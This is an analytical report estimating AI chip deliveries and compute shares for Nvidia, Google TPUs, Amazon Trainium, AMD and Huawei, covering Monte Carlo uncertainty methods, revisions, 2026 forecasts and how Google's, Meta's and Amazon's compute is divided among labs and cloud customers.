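If the two sites held just over a million chips, they had about 74% of all Trainium2. That would require both shares in the table to be close to the top of their ranges, for example with 85% of Anthropic's chips at the two sites and 87% of all Trainium2 held by Anthropic. Alternatively, the sites may have held fewer chips than Epoch AI believed. We can't tell from the disclosure which explanation is right.

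Epoch AI got a reasonable minimum by counting the chips it could trace to particular buildings. Most of the error came from extrapolating to the chips it couldn't trace. The published range of 1.3–2.7 million barely includes the figure Amazon disclosed. Epoch AI says that most of the 90% intervals in its database extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the middle estimate. An interval of that width around 2.5 million would have run from 1.7 million to 3.8 million and missed Amazon's figure. The error bars on such an estimate are partly guesswork, and a single disclosure can be more informative than extensive modelling.

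Amazon's figure doesn't include delivery dates, so Epoch AI spreads the chips over time using a SemiAnalysis production chart. This gives about 300,000 chips in 2024, 450,000 in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second half.

The disclosure also leaves out Amazon's older AI chips, the first Trainium and the Inferentia family, which was designed for inference. Figures from two analysis firms imply very different numbers of these chips in 2024, about 200,000 (SemiAnalysis) and about a million (Omdia). This uncertainty matters little because each chip has only about 30% of the peak speed of a Trainium2, so even a million of them would provide less than a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's own AI chips.

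### How Monte Carlo simulation combines the uncertainties

Every figure in these calculations is uncertain, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how uncertain the result is. Epoch AI gives each input a range of possible values, with some more likely than others. A computer then picks a random value for each input from its range, does the calculation and records the answer, and repeats this many times.

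Suppose Google bought only v6e chips in 2025, with a 90% chance that it spent between $11 billion and $13 billion and a 90% chance that each chip cost between $3,400 and $5,000. In one run, the computer might randomly draw $11.4 billion and $4,600, which gives 2.5 million chips, and in the next, $12.6 billion and $3,900, which gives 3.2 million. After many runs, the median is about 2.9 million chips, and 90% of the results are between about 2.35 million and 3.6 million.

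A simpler approach would be to divide the lowest spending by the highest price, which gives 2.2 million chips, and the highest spending by the lowest price, which gives 3.8 million. The simulated range is narrower because the two inputs seldom reach opposite extremes in the same run. Nearly all of its width comes from uncertainty about the price, so better information about Google's spending would hardly narrow it.

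Epoch AI models prices with log-normal distributions, which treat errors as multiples, so a price is as likely to be 1.3 times too high as 1.3 times too low. The resulting delivery estimates have the same shape. For the third quarter of 2022, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia delivered 215,200 A100s, the GPU that preceded the H100, with a range from 165,507 to 279,450, or a factor of about 1.3 in each direction. Epoch AI leaves these figures unrounded because adding unrounded numbers is slightly more accurate, but it warns readers not to take them as precise.

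A simulation that draws every input independently will make annual and cumulative totals look more certain than they are. Suppose that each of four equal quarters has an error of about 30%. If the errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel, and the error for the year will be about 15%. But if Epoch AI has the price of a chip wrong, it probably has it wrong in all four quarters, and the error for the year stays near 30%. Errors are also shared across TPU generations, because their estimated prices all depend on Broadcom's profit margin.

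A simulation accounts only for the uncertainties included in it. The pricing bug, the 36% revision to TPU compute and the 2.5 million Trainium2 chips were all mistakes in the model or its assumptions, and more random draws would not have exposed any of them. Nvidia's Blackwell total and Amazon's Trainium2 total have been more useful for gauging the size of the errors.

### How the inputs changed in 2026

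The TPU calculation has become harder because Broadcom has more customers. It had five buyers for its custom chips in December 2025, up from three a few months earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and six by September 2026, according to The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips*. The six include Meta and OpenAI, whose chips are not TPUs. Two more customers, which Broadcom hasn't named, had placed orders worth $6 billion by June, with deliveries due to start in late 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. HSBC expected Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to fall to 78% in 2026.

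Errors in estimating the TPU's share of Broadcom's custom chip revenue matter more as that revenue grows. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its fourth quarter alone, more than it earned from AI chips in all of fiscal 2025. If custom chips are still 65% of that, an error of ten percentage points in the TPU's share would change the estimate for a single quarter by $1.4 billion, or nearly 120,000 v7 chips. In 2025, the same error would have changed the total for the whole year by about as much.

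Google is also no longer the only buyer of TPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic has committed to more than a million, buying about 400,000 directly and renting the other 600,000 through Google Cloud. An estimate based on Broadcom's revenue therefore needs the share that comes from all TPU sales, because Google's share would now miss the TPUs Anthropic buys directly.

These direct sales also make the price per chip harder to estimate. Anthropic ordered $10 billion of TPUs in 2025. If that order covers the 400,000 chips it is buying directly, the price is $25,000 per chip, about twice the $12,000 Google pays for a v7. Anthropic probably paid more because it ordered complete systems, with servers and networking included. Dividing $10 billion by $12,000 would then give more than 800,000 chips, double the real number. The terms may have changed since. *博通 AVGO*, published by the Chinese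 technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) in July 2026, reported that Anthropic's orders were moving from whole systems to the chips at their core. That change would lower Broadcom's revenue per TPU even if deliveries stayed the same.

Google is now having the TPU 8t made through the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, while Broadcom supplies the TPU 8i. A count of TPUs based on Broadcom's revenue will therefore miss every 8t.

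Josh You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, therefore estimates only Broadcom's shipments for the third quarter of 2026. The estimate is roughly 800,000 chips, about 65% more than the second quarter's implied total of around 485,000. Total computing power doubled, so the average chip went from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5. That is slightly above a v7's 2.33 H100e, which may be because Broadcom started shipping the 8i that quarter or because of rounding.

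These numbers are hard to reconcile with a forecast of 4.3 million TPUs for 2026 in the Wallstreetcn article. If Broadcom shipped no more in the first quarter than in the second, about 2.5 million chips would have to ship in the fourth quarter, three times as many as in the third. MediaTek's chips might make up some of the difference but are unlikely to make up all of it. Forecasts for 2028 differ even more. The research firm Wolfe expects about 7 million TPUs, and a survey of suppliers by the bank Mizuho points to 35 million, although Mizuho's own model had about 7 million custom chips.

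Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, adds new uncertainty to estimates for Trainium. Amazon has said that demand is strong but not how many of the chips it has. Morgan Stanley forecast in February 2025 that TSMC would make about 180,000 of them that year. Epoch AI considered this forecast too uncertain to use and left Trainium3 out of its model in early 2026, accepting that its total for Amazon might be too low.

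Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That comes to about 560,000 chips a quarter, or 2.25 million a year. Amazon also installs Nvidia GPUs, and Jassy didn't separate the two. If Trainium made up 30% of the chips, Amazon was adding about 170,000 Trainium chips a quarter. If it made up 80%, Amazon was adding about 450,000. In the second half of 2025, the average was 325,000 Trainium2 chips a quarter. Jassy's remark therefore sets an upper limit on Trainium deliveries at that pace but gives little indication of how far below it they were.

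Amazon intends to sell Trainium to customers outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Those sales may provide better evidence of how many chips it has delivered, because outsiders could try to estimate the number from revenue, as they do for Nvidia.

Nvidia's own figures changed least, but future comparisons with them will need care. Huang's totals stop in October 2025 and exclude China. Nvidia received permission in late 2025 to sell the H200 there, so a later total that also excluded China would omit chips that the revenue model counts. On its slide, Nvidia also applied its new practice of counting dies to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

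## Each chip family's share of world AI compute, and how it has changed

By the end of 2025, chip designers had delivered AI compute equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's GPUs accounted for roughly two-thirds of that, Google's TPUs for a little under a fifth, and Amazon's chips for about a twentieth.

| Chip family | H100e delivered by the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 13.2 million | 66% |
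| Google TPUs | 3.6 million | 18% |
| AMD Instinct | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.7 million | 4% |

The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. Several of these stop before the end of the year, so the table extends them through December at each company's latest delivery pace. It also replaces Epoch AI's older Trainium2 count with the 1.4 million chips that Amazon disclosed, which provide 4.6% of the total. Amazon's older chips add about 0.19 million, based on a speculative estimate of a million chips.

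In a related analysis, Epoch AI instead assumed that sales kept growing at their average rate since early 2024. Making that assumption here raises the total to nearly 21 million H100e but changes no share by more than a percentage point.

### How far off the shares could be

The TPU total is the main source of uncertainty in these shares. For the v6e in the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 522,000 to 855,000 H100e, a factor of about 1.3 either side of the middle estimate. If the whole TPU total were off by that factor, the TPU share could be anywhere from 15% to 23%, and Nvidia's would correspondingly go from 69% down to 63%. Nvidia's own disclosure implies about 0.9 million H100e more than Epoch AI's model does, which would raise Nvidia's share to 68%, in the upper part of that range.

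Epoch AI's revisions in early 2026 had effects of similar size. With the old count of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, Amazon's share would be 9%. Without January's 36% increase in TPU compute, the TPU's share would be 14%.

The choice of number format matters as much as any of these. Counting the v6e at its FP8 speed, which is half its INT8 speed, would cut the TPU share to about 13%.

The total also omits custom chips such as Meta's and Microsoft's, which Epoch AI leaves out of its data. If all the omitted chips made up a tenth of the world's compute, the most that Epoch AI considers likely, Nvidia's share would be 60%.

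### Why Nvidia's share fell

In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia had 100% of the stock in early 2022 and 95% at the end of that year. The next table continues the series, using the lower Trainium2 count throughout.

| Chip family | Stock, end of 2023 | Stock, end of 2024 | Stock, end of 2025 | Shipments, 2024 | Shipments, January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 87% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 65% |
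| TPU | 13% | 14% | 18% | 14% | 20% |
| Amazon | no data | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| AMD | no data | 8% | 6% | 11% | 5% |
| Huawei | no data | 3% | 4% | 3% | 4% |

Nvidia's starting share of 100% is an artefact of missing data. Epoch AI's Nvidia series begins in early 2022, its TPU series in the last quarter of that year, and the other three in 2024. Google was already using TPUs in early 2022, but the count omits them.

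In the January 2026 version of the data, Nvidia's share of new shipments falls from 84% in the last quarter of 2023 to 62% in the next, because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data then. Nvidia delivered 27% more computing power in that second quarter, so it is unlikely to have lost a fifth of the market in three months. Epoch AI doesn't correct for the missing makers because they accounted for less than 10% of all the compute delivered by early 2024. That is reasonable for estimating the world total, but a gap of that size matters a good deal for market shares.

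Comparing only Nvidia and Google avoids part of the problem. TPUs made up 15% of the two families' combined shipments in 2023, 18% in 2024 and 24% in the first nine months of 2025. If they also made up about 15% in early 2022, Nvidia's real share then was at most 85%, and at least 15 of the 34 percentage points it appears to have lost by the end of 2025 are an artifact of the data.

The rest of the decline is real, but most of it didn't happen in 2025. Nvidia's share of new shipments was about the same in 2024 and 2025. TPUs gained six percentage points, while AMD lost six and Amazon two. AMD's deliveries grew only about 14% on an annual basis, while the market more than doubled.

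### How quickly shipments change the stock

Nvidia's share of the stock fell in 2025 even though its share of shipments held steady. The stock still contained many chips from 2022 and 2023, when Nvidia's recorded share was higher, and each new delivery diluted them. The calculation for any family is:

new share of stock = (old stock × old share + deliveries × share of deliveries) ÷ (old stock + deliveries)

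About 13 million H100e of the stock arrived in 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that pace held throughout 2026, deliveries would total about 33 million H100e and the stock would reach about 53 million. That is 2.6 times the stock a year earlier, the same growth that Epoch AI reported for computing capacity in November 2026.

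Chips delivered in 2026 would then make up 62% of the stock. Starting from 18%, the TPU's share at the end of the year would depend on its share of deliveries as follows:

| TPU's share of 2026 deliveries | TPU's share of the stock at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 19% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 40% | 32% |

Even if TPUs had doubled their share of shipments from 20% to 40% on 1 January, they would still make up less than a third of the stock in December. Rapid market growth speeds up the change. If deliveries had stayed at 13 million H100e, the same 40% share would have raised TPUs to only 27% of the stock.

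### Share of revenue

Nvidia's share is higher when measured in dollars than in computing power. The figures below are for the third quarter of 2025, the last complete quarter in Epoch AI's table.

| Chip family | Share of H100e delivered | Share of spending on chips | Average price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 64% | 79% | $16,600 |
| TPU | 21% | 7% | $4,500 |
| Amazon | 6% | 3% | $6,100 |
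| AMD | 5% | 4% | $10,200 |
| Huawei | 4% | 7% | $28,400 |

Buyers paid almost four times as much for an H100e from Nvidia as Google paid for one from Broadcom. Production costs explain little of this difference. A B200 costs about $2,500 per H100e to make, and a TPU costs roughly $1,600–2,200, based on the 50–65% gross margin assumed for Broadcom in Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Most of the difference is therefore Nvidia's profit, though some of it pays for the processors and circuit boards that Nvidia sells with its GPUs.

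Nvidia's company-wide gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. Huawei's chips cost even more per H100e than Nvidia's, and export rules keep Chinese customers from buying Nvidia's best GPUs.

### Deliveries in 2026

NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. This revenue is hard to convert into a number of GPUs because the quarter included the first shipments of Vera Rubin systems, which contain Rubin GPUs.

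The previous quarter is easier to convert because, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales. It also covers almost the same months as You's estimate of 2 million H100e of TPUs. That estimate is probably for Broadcom's fiscal quarter that ended in early August, since Broadcom had not published any later figures.

Nvidia's total revenue in that quarter was $96.2 billion. Data centres brought in about 93% of revenue in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If their share was similar in the earlier quarter, and compute made up 80–85% of data-centre revenue, as it has in recent years, Nvidia sold $72–76 billion of compute. At $33,000–43,000 per Blackwell GPU, that is 1.7–2.3 million GPUs, or 4.2–5.8 million H100e.

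On these figures, TPUs made up 26–32% of combined TPU and Nvidia GPU deliveries, up from 25% a year earlier, a gain of between one and seven percentage points.

A comparison with the whole market gives a similar result. The five families together delivered about 3.2 million H100e in the same months of 2025. Multiplying by 2.5 gives about 8 million, of which TPUs would be a quarter, up from 21–22% in 2025. But Broadcom had shipped only half as much TPU compute in the previous quarter, or about 16% of the market. The TPU share of deliveries swings a lot from quarter to quarter, and its share of the total stock of compute is probably still below a fifth. These figures leave out the TPUs that Google has made through MediaTek.

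In October 2026, Amazon was adding about 560,000 AI chips a quarter, but that figure includes Nvidia GPUs, so it gives only an upper limit on Trainium's share of shipments. If all of them were Trainium3s, each worth about 1.3 H100e, Amazon would have been adding 0.7 million H100e a quarter, about 8% of a world total of roughly 9 million. Since many of the chips were Nvidia's, Trainium's share can't be much above the 6% it had in 2025 and may well be lower.

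Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in September 2026 that its TPU business was twice as large as the nearest hyperscaler's chip business, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). The nearest rival is presumably Amazon. Google's chips had more than three times the H100e of Amazon's at the end of 2025, so Kurian was probably comparing revenue from outside customers rather than computing power. Amazon is a stronger competitor by that measure because it rents so much Trainium to Anthropic.

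Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported cloud revenue of $24.77 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up 82% from a year earlier. According to ServerNews, this was the first quarter to include sales of TPUs to other companies. The revenue figure also covers rentals, software and other services, so it can't be used to count chips.

The TPU's share of revenue seems to be rising slowly. Constellation Research reported that Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the quarter that ended around the start of November. If custom chips were 65% of that and Google accounted for 78% of the custom chips, TPUs brought in about $11 billion. Nvidia's compute revenue in nearly the same months was probably $86–91 billion. That would give TPUs about 11% of the two families' combined revenue, up from 8% in the third quarter of 2025.

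The mix of Nvidia's customers is also changing. Sales to hyperscalers were $60.1 billion in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), while other data-centre customers bought $47.5 billion, 195% more than a year earlier. These figures imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71%, and that their share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from 69% to 56%. Their share would fall if Google and Amazon were replacing GPUs with their own chips. But hyperscalers also rent GPUs from smaller cloud companies, which would shift sales from one group to the other without reducing Nvidia's total.

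### Orders and forecasts

Announcements about future chips suggest a much larger shift than deliveries do. In mid-2025, SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* (2025) noted "massive upward revisions" in TPU orders for 2026, which it attributed to Google's plan to sell systems to outside customers. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* reports that production forecasts for 2026 rose from about 2 million TPUs to about 4 million. Broadcom's deliveries so far have been well below that pace.

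The same forecasts are for 5 million TPUs in 2027 and 7 million in 2028, increases of 25% and 40%. The market's total computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the average TPU would have to double in power in 2027 for TPUs to keep their share. Either these forecasts are too low, the whole market's growth is about to slow sharply, or the TPU's share will fall.

Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) forecasts that the ten largest users will install three times as many custom-chip servers in 2027 as in 2024, or about 44% more each year. The forecast counts servers, so it excludes any added compute from faster chips.

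Forecasts in dollars and gigawatts are bolder. In August 2026, Morgan Stanley expected Google to sell 0.3 GW of TPUs in the second half of the year, 3.2 GW in 2027 and 4.2 GW in 2028, with revenue of $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028. Broadcom's Hock Tan forecast AI revenue of $115 billion in 2027 and chip revenue of $230 billion in 2028, according to 鲍. An analyst on the call asked how the figures added up when Broadcom's prices were so far below Nvidia's. Even if Tan is right, Broadcom's AI revenue for all of 2027 will be less than the $130 billion in total revenue that Nvidia expects for the quarter ending in January 2027.

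### What limits a faster shift

TPUs and Trainium could take share from Nvidia faster if their designers could get more of them made. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. TSMC and others could have fabricated more processors, but there wasn't enough memory or packaging capacity to finish them. Newer designs need more of both. Broadcom's latest packaging platform fits up to 12 HBM stacks and more than twice the silicon area of conventional packages, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

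Nvidia has the most money to reserve this capacity. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71–72% on next quarter's $130 billion of revenue, so production will cost it about $37 billion, and the commitments would cover more than ten quarters of production at that rate. They may leave less capacity for rivals, but they also give suppliers a reason to expand, which would eventually help every chip designer.

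Google ordered packaging for 3 million TPUs from Intel because demand exceeded TSMC's capacity, according to a ServerNews headline. If those chips were as powerful as the v7, they would provide 7 million H100e, nearly twice the compute of all TPUs delivered by the end of 2025. Broadcom also shipped 65% more TPUs in one quarter than in the previous one, so supply can grow even in the short run.

Customers also have to pay for the chips. CRN reports that Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance more than 20 GW of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Morgan Stanley's forecast implies a price of about $26 billion per gigawatt of TPUs, so 20 GW would cost over $500 billion. The first $35 billion of the financing closed in June.

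Nvidia's software may be another obstacle. Developers have written a great deal of AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another chip takes time and skilled engineers. The near-tripling of Nvidia's sales outside the hyperscalers is consistent with this, since smaller companies are least able to spare the engineers. But those companies have also had little chance to buy anything else, because Google has only just begun selling TPUs and Amazon still only rents out Trainium. We therefore can't tell from sales figures whether they chose Nvidia for its software or because they had few alternatives.

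There is better evidence that the software barrier is falling for large buyers. In SemiAnalysis's inference tests, the TPU v7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300, which would be impossible if its software were still poor. Anthropic already runs Claude on all three chip families. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that AMD and other smaller rivals were starting to win customers from Nvidia even before Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive in November 2026, and that his departure will probably reinforce the trend.

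Nvidia's prices show little sign of pressure from rivals so far. A company losing customers to cheaper chips would normally have to cut prices, which would lower its gross margin, but Nvidia's rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026. The forecast of 71–72% for the next quarter could be a first sign of price cuts, though the high cost of starting Rubin production would also lower the margin.

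## How much compute goes to the owners' own labs and how much to cloud customers

Delivery figures show how much compute each chip family provides, but not which labs can use it. Epoch AI works this out by estimating how many chips each company owns, removing those that aren't running yet, and dividing the rest among the owner's AI lab, its other businesses and its cloud customers. Each step has less evidence behind it than the last. Nvidia tells investors a fair amount about who buys its GPUs, while Google has given only a rough split of its computing power and Meta no hard numbers.

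### Who owns the chips

Until 2026, custom chips were easy to assign to an owner because Google owned every TPU and Amazon owned every Trainium. Nvidia's GPUs are harder to assign because they have many buyers.

Nvidia often discloses what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. The figure has been close to half since 2024, but the group it covers has changed. In the quarter to July 2025, about 50% came from large cloud providers, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In the quarter to January 2026, slightly over 50% came from hyperscalers, a group that also includes Meta. Meta buys more than a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre products, so the five companies' combined share fell from about 60% to a little over 50%. However, Nvidia's later accounts imply a hyperscaler share of 69% for the quarter to October 2025, and Nvidia may now be counting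 more companies in the group.

Bloomberg analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in the year through January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Alphabet for 5.6%. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue that year, so each company's share of data-centre revenue is a little higher. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 GPUs in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

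Epoch AI then compares these shares with capital spending, which the companies do report. If Meta had kept its 11% share in 2025, Nvidia's part of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in a year when Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. Epoch therefore raises Meta's share to 13%. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, and nearly all of it on equipment because it leases its buildings, so Epoch gives Oracle 7–8%. The check doesn't work for Google or Amazon, because Google's spending includes TPUs and the buildings for them, and Amazon's includes warehouses.

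The table's last column counts all the AI chips each company owned, including custom ones. The totals are Epoch's, and those for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from a summary on longform.social.

| Owner | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 | All AI compute owned, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8% | 9% | 5.0 million H100e |
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | just under 3.5 million |
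| Amazon | 8% | 9% | 2.5 million |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | 2.3 million |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% | just over 1 million |

A share of revenue isn't quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers pay less. If hyperscalers buy a fraction *h* of the GPUs at a discount *d*, a dollar of theirs buys more GPUs than the average dollar by this factor:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

SemiAnalysis reports discounts of 5–10%. If hyperscalers buy half of all GPUs at a 10% discount, they get about 6% more GPUs than their share of revenue suggests (0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06).

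Some owners disclose enough for a more direct count. CoreWeave reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024, but after that it reported only megawatts. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's sales mix to convert the later megawatts into GPUs, and gets about 0.85 million H100e at the end of 2025. For xAI, it adds up the chips at the company's two large sites near Memphis and gets about 0.55 million H100e. Chinese compute is much harder to count. Chinese customers had officially bought about 0.4 million H100e from Nvidia, and Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in another 0.3 to 1.6 million in 2024 and 2025.

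About a quarter of Nvidia's compute still has no named owner. Much of it probably belongs to the dozens of smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI also cautions that it relies on the research that analysts share publicly, so firms with access to the rest may have better numbers.

### Chips that aren't running yet

Epoch AI works out the share of a company's chips that are running as follows:

share running = chips owned one installation period ago ÷ chips owned now

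By the end of 2025, 20 million H100e had been delivered worldwide, up from about 16 million at the end of September and about 12 million at the end of June. So about 80% of the year-end total was running if installation takes one quarter, or about 60% if it takes two.

Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 CoreWeave needed only about five weeks to install new GPUs, so about 92% of its chips were running at the end of the year. Epoch assumes 69% for Google. At more than $30,000 per GPU, keeping a quarter's purchases in storage would have tied up billions of dollars for CoreWeave, and Google has the same reason to install chips quickly. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in a talk published by Alphabet (2026) that the company tries to have chips and buildings ready together, so that it doesn't have "inventory sitting in a warehouse waiting for months". She gave no figures, but if Google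 comes close to that aim, 69% is too low.

Assuming the same installation delay for every chip can also understate the share that is running. Suppose a company's stock grows from 1 million to 3 million H100e in a year. If every chip took a year to install, 1 million would be running at the end of the year. If two-thirds took a year and the rest started immediately, 1.67 million would be running, even though the typical chip still waited a year.

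### How much of Google's compute DeepMind uses

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 3.7 million H100e of TPUs and 1.2 million of Nvidia GPUs at the end of 2025. With 69% running, it had about 3.4 million to use. Epoch then splits these chips between Google Cloud and the rest of Google, and guesses how much of each part went to DeepMind:

DeepMind's compute = running compute × (Cloud's share × DeepMind's part of Cloud + the rest × DeepMind's part of the rest)

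DeepMind needs part of Cloud's compute because Google Cloud sells businesses access to Gemini models. Epoch's central figures give 3.4 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) = 3.4 million × 0.46, or about 1.6 million H100e.

The same figures divide Google's running chips as follows:

| Use | Share | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customers who rent chips or run other companies' models | 33% | 1.1 million H100e |
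| DeepMind's research, and Gemini in Google's consumer products | 29% | 1.0 million |
| Other Google work, such as choosing advertisements | 22% | 0.7 million |
| Gemini models sold through Google Cloud | 18% | 0.6 million |

Only the even split between Cloud and the rest of Google comes from Google itself. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi said that "just over half" of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Cloud in 2026. For 2025, Epoch relies on a news article that said Google expected to give Cloud around half. It isn't clear whether Google measures the split in watts, dollars or computing power.

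The next table moves one input at a time to the ends of Epoch's 90% range and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | DeepMind's compute (million H100e) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs owned | 3.7 million H100e | 3.1–4.5 million | 1.4–1.8 | Estimate from Broadcom's revenue |
| Nvidia GPUs owned | 1.2 million H100e | 0.9–1.6 million | 1.5–1.7 | Estimate from analysts' shares |
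| Share running | 69% | 55–88% | 1.3–2.0 | Assumed installation delay |
| Cloud's share | 50% | 45–55% | 1.5–1.6 | Google's statements |
| DeepMind's part of Cloud | 35% | 20–61% | 1.3–2.0 | Guess |
| DeepMind's part of the rest | 57% | 40–81% | 1.3–2.0 | Guess |

The input that Google disclosed hardly affects the result, while the installation delay and the two guesses can each change it by several hundred thousand H100e. Epoch also assumes that if one guess is too high, the other probably is too, which widens the range to 1.0–2.5 million. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Google had about 4 million H100e running, assuming a one-quarter installation delay. Under the same guesses about DeepMind's share, DeepMind would have 1.8 million, slightly more than OpenAI instead of slightly less.

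Some evidence supports these guesses. Cloud had about 1.7 million H100e running. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Google third in selling AI models to businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic probably served all its customers with less than 1 million H100e, so Gemini sales through Cloud probably used less than that. Epoch thinks they used less than half of Cloud's compute.

For the rest of Google, Epoch looks at "Alphabet-level activities", a line in Alphabet's accounts that consists mainly of shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, compared with the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. But Google pays less per unit of compute, so DeepMind may well have had as much research compute as OpenAI, around 0.9 million H100e. That alone would be over half of Google's compute outside Cloud.

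SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's share higher still, estimating that training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with what Google has said. If Cloud gets half, only about a tenth is left for the Gemini app, AI answers in search, YouTube and advertising. That seems low, because Meta uses a great deal of compute to choose advertisements and posts, and Google's advertising business brings in about as much revenue as Meta's.

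Ashkenazi said Google uses "predominantly TPUs internally", which allows a rough estimate of how its TPUs were split between Cloud and the rest of the company. If everything outside Cloud ran on TPUs, it would have used about 2.5 million of the 3.7 million H100e of TPU capacity that Google owned. Cloud would have had the other 1.2 million, about a third, and all the Nvidia GPUs. Some of Cloud's TPUs ran Gemini for businesses, so outside customers would have rented less than a third of Google's TPU capacity.

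The division has probably shifted since then. In July 2026, executives said compute went first to frontier AI, and then to Search, YouTube and Cloud, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. But The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity that its own researchers are ...* describes Google researchers waiting for TPUs because the company had promised so many to customers. In August, SemiAnalysis' *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* listed poor compute allocation among DeepMind's problems. These reports don't prove that DeepMind's share fell, since its researchers may simply have wanted more compute, but they do make it risky to apply the 46% from 2025 to Google's much larger fleet in 2026.

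### Meta's recommender systems

Meta's recommender systems choose which posts, videos and ads each person sees. They are large transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and run on the same kinds of GPU as chatbots. Meta's total compute is therefore a poor guide to how much its frontier lab can use.

Epoch AI estimates that 1.7 million of Meta's 2.3 million H100e were running. It assigns 52% of those to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adds about 0.1 million that Meta may have rented from cloud companies, giving the lab a total of 1.0 million. The 52% is a rough guess, with a range of 33% to 81%. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 said recommendation systems took 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, while SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the lab.

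Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommenders. Its lab could still have gotten more than half of the AI chips, because the core business's share also includes spending unrelated to AI. For example, if 70% of total spending went to AI and the core business received 51%, including the 30% unrelated to AI, recommenders would account for only 21%. The lab would get the other 49%, which is 70% of the AI spending.

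### Anthropic's share of Trainium, and Amazon's own use

Epoch AI has not made such a calculation for Amazon, but it has roughly estimated how much Trainium2 Anthropic used. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that half of this, 0.7 GW, was Trainium2. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips need about 1.2 GW, so Anthropic would have used about 58% of them.

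Both inputs are weak, because OpenAI was estimating a competitor's capacity and the half is Epoch's assumption, based largely on the size of Amazon's Indiana campus. Epoch's counts for individual sites suggest a higher share. The Indiana campus alone would hold 51% of Amazon's disclosed total, and Anthropic was probably the only major user there. Adding the Mississippi site, where Anthropic's exclusive use is likely but less certain, gives the 74% mentioned earlier. The two sites would draw about 0.9 GW, or 64% of Anthropic's 1.4 GW, which is within Epoch's range of 35–70%. Unless Epoch has overcounted the chips at these sites, 58% is probably too low.

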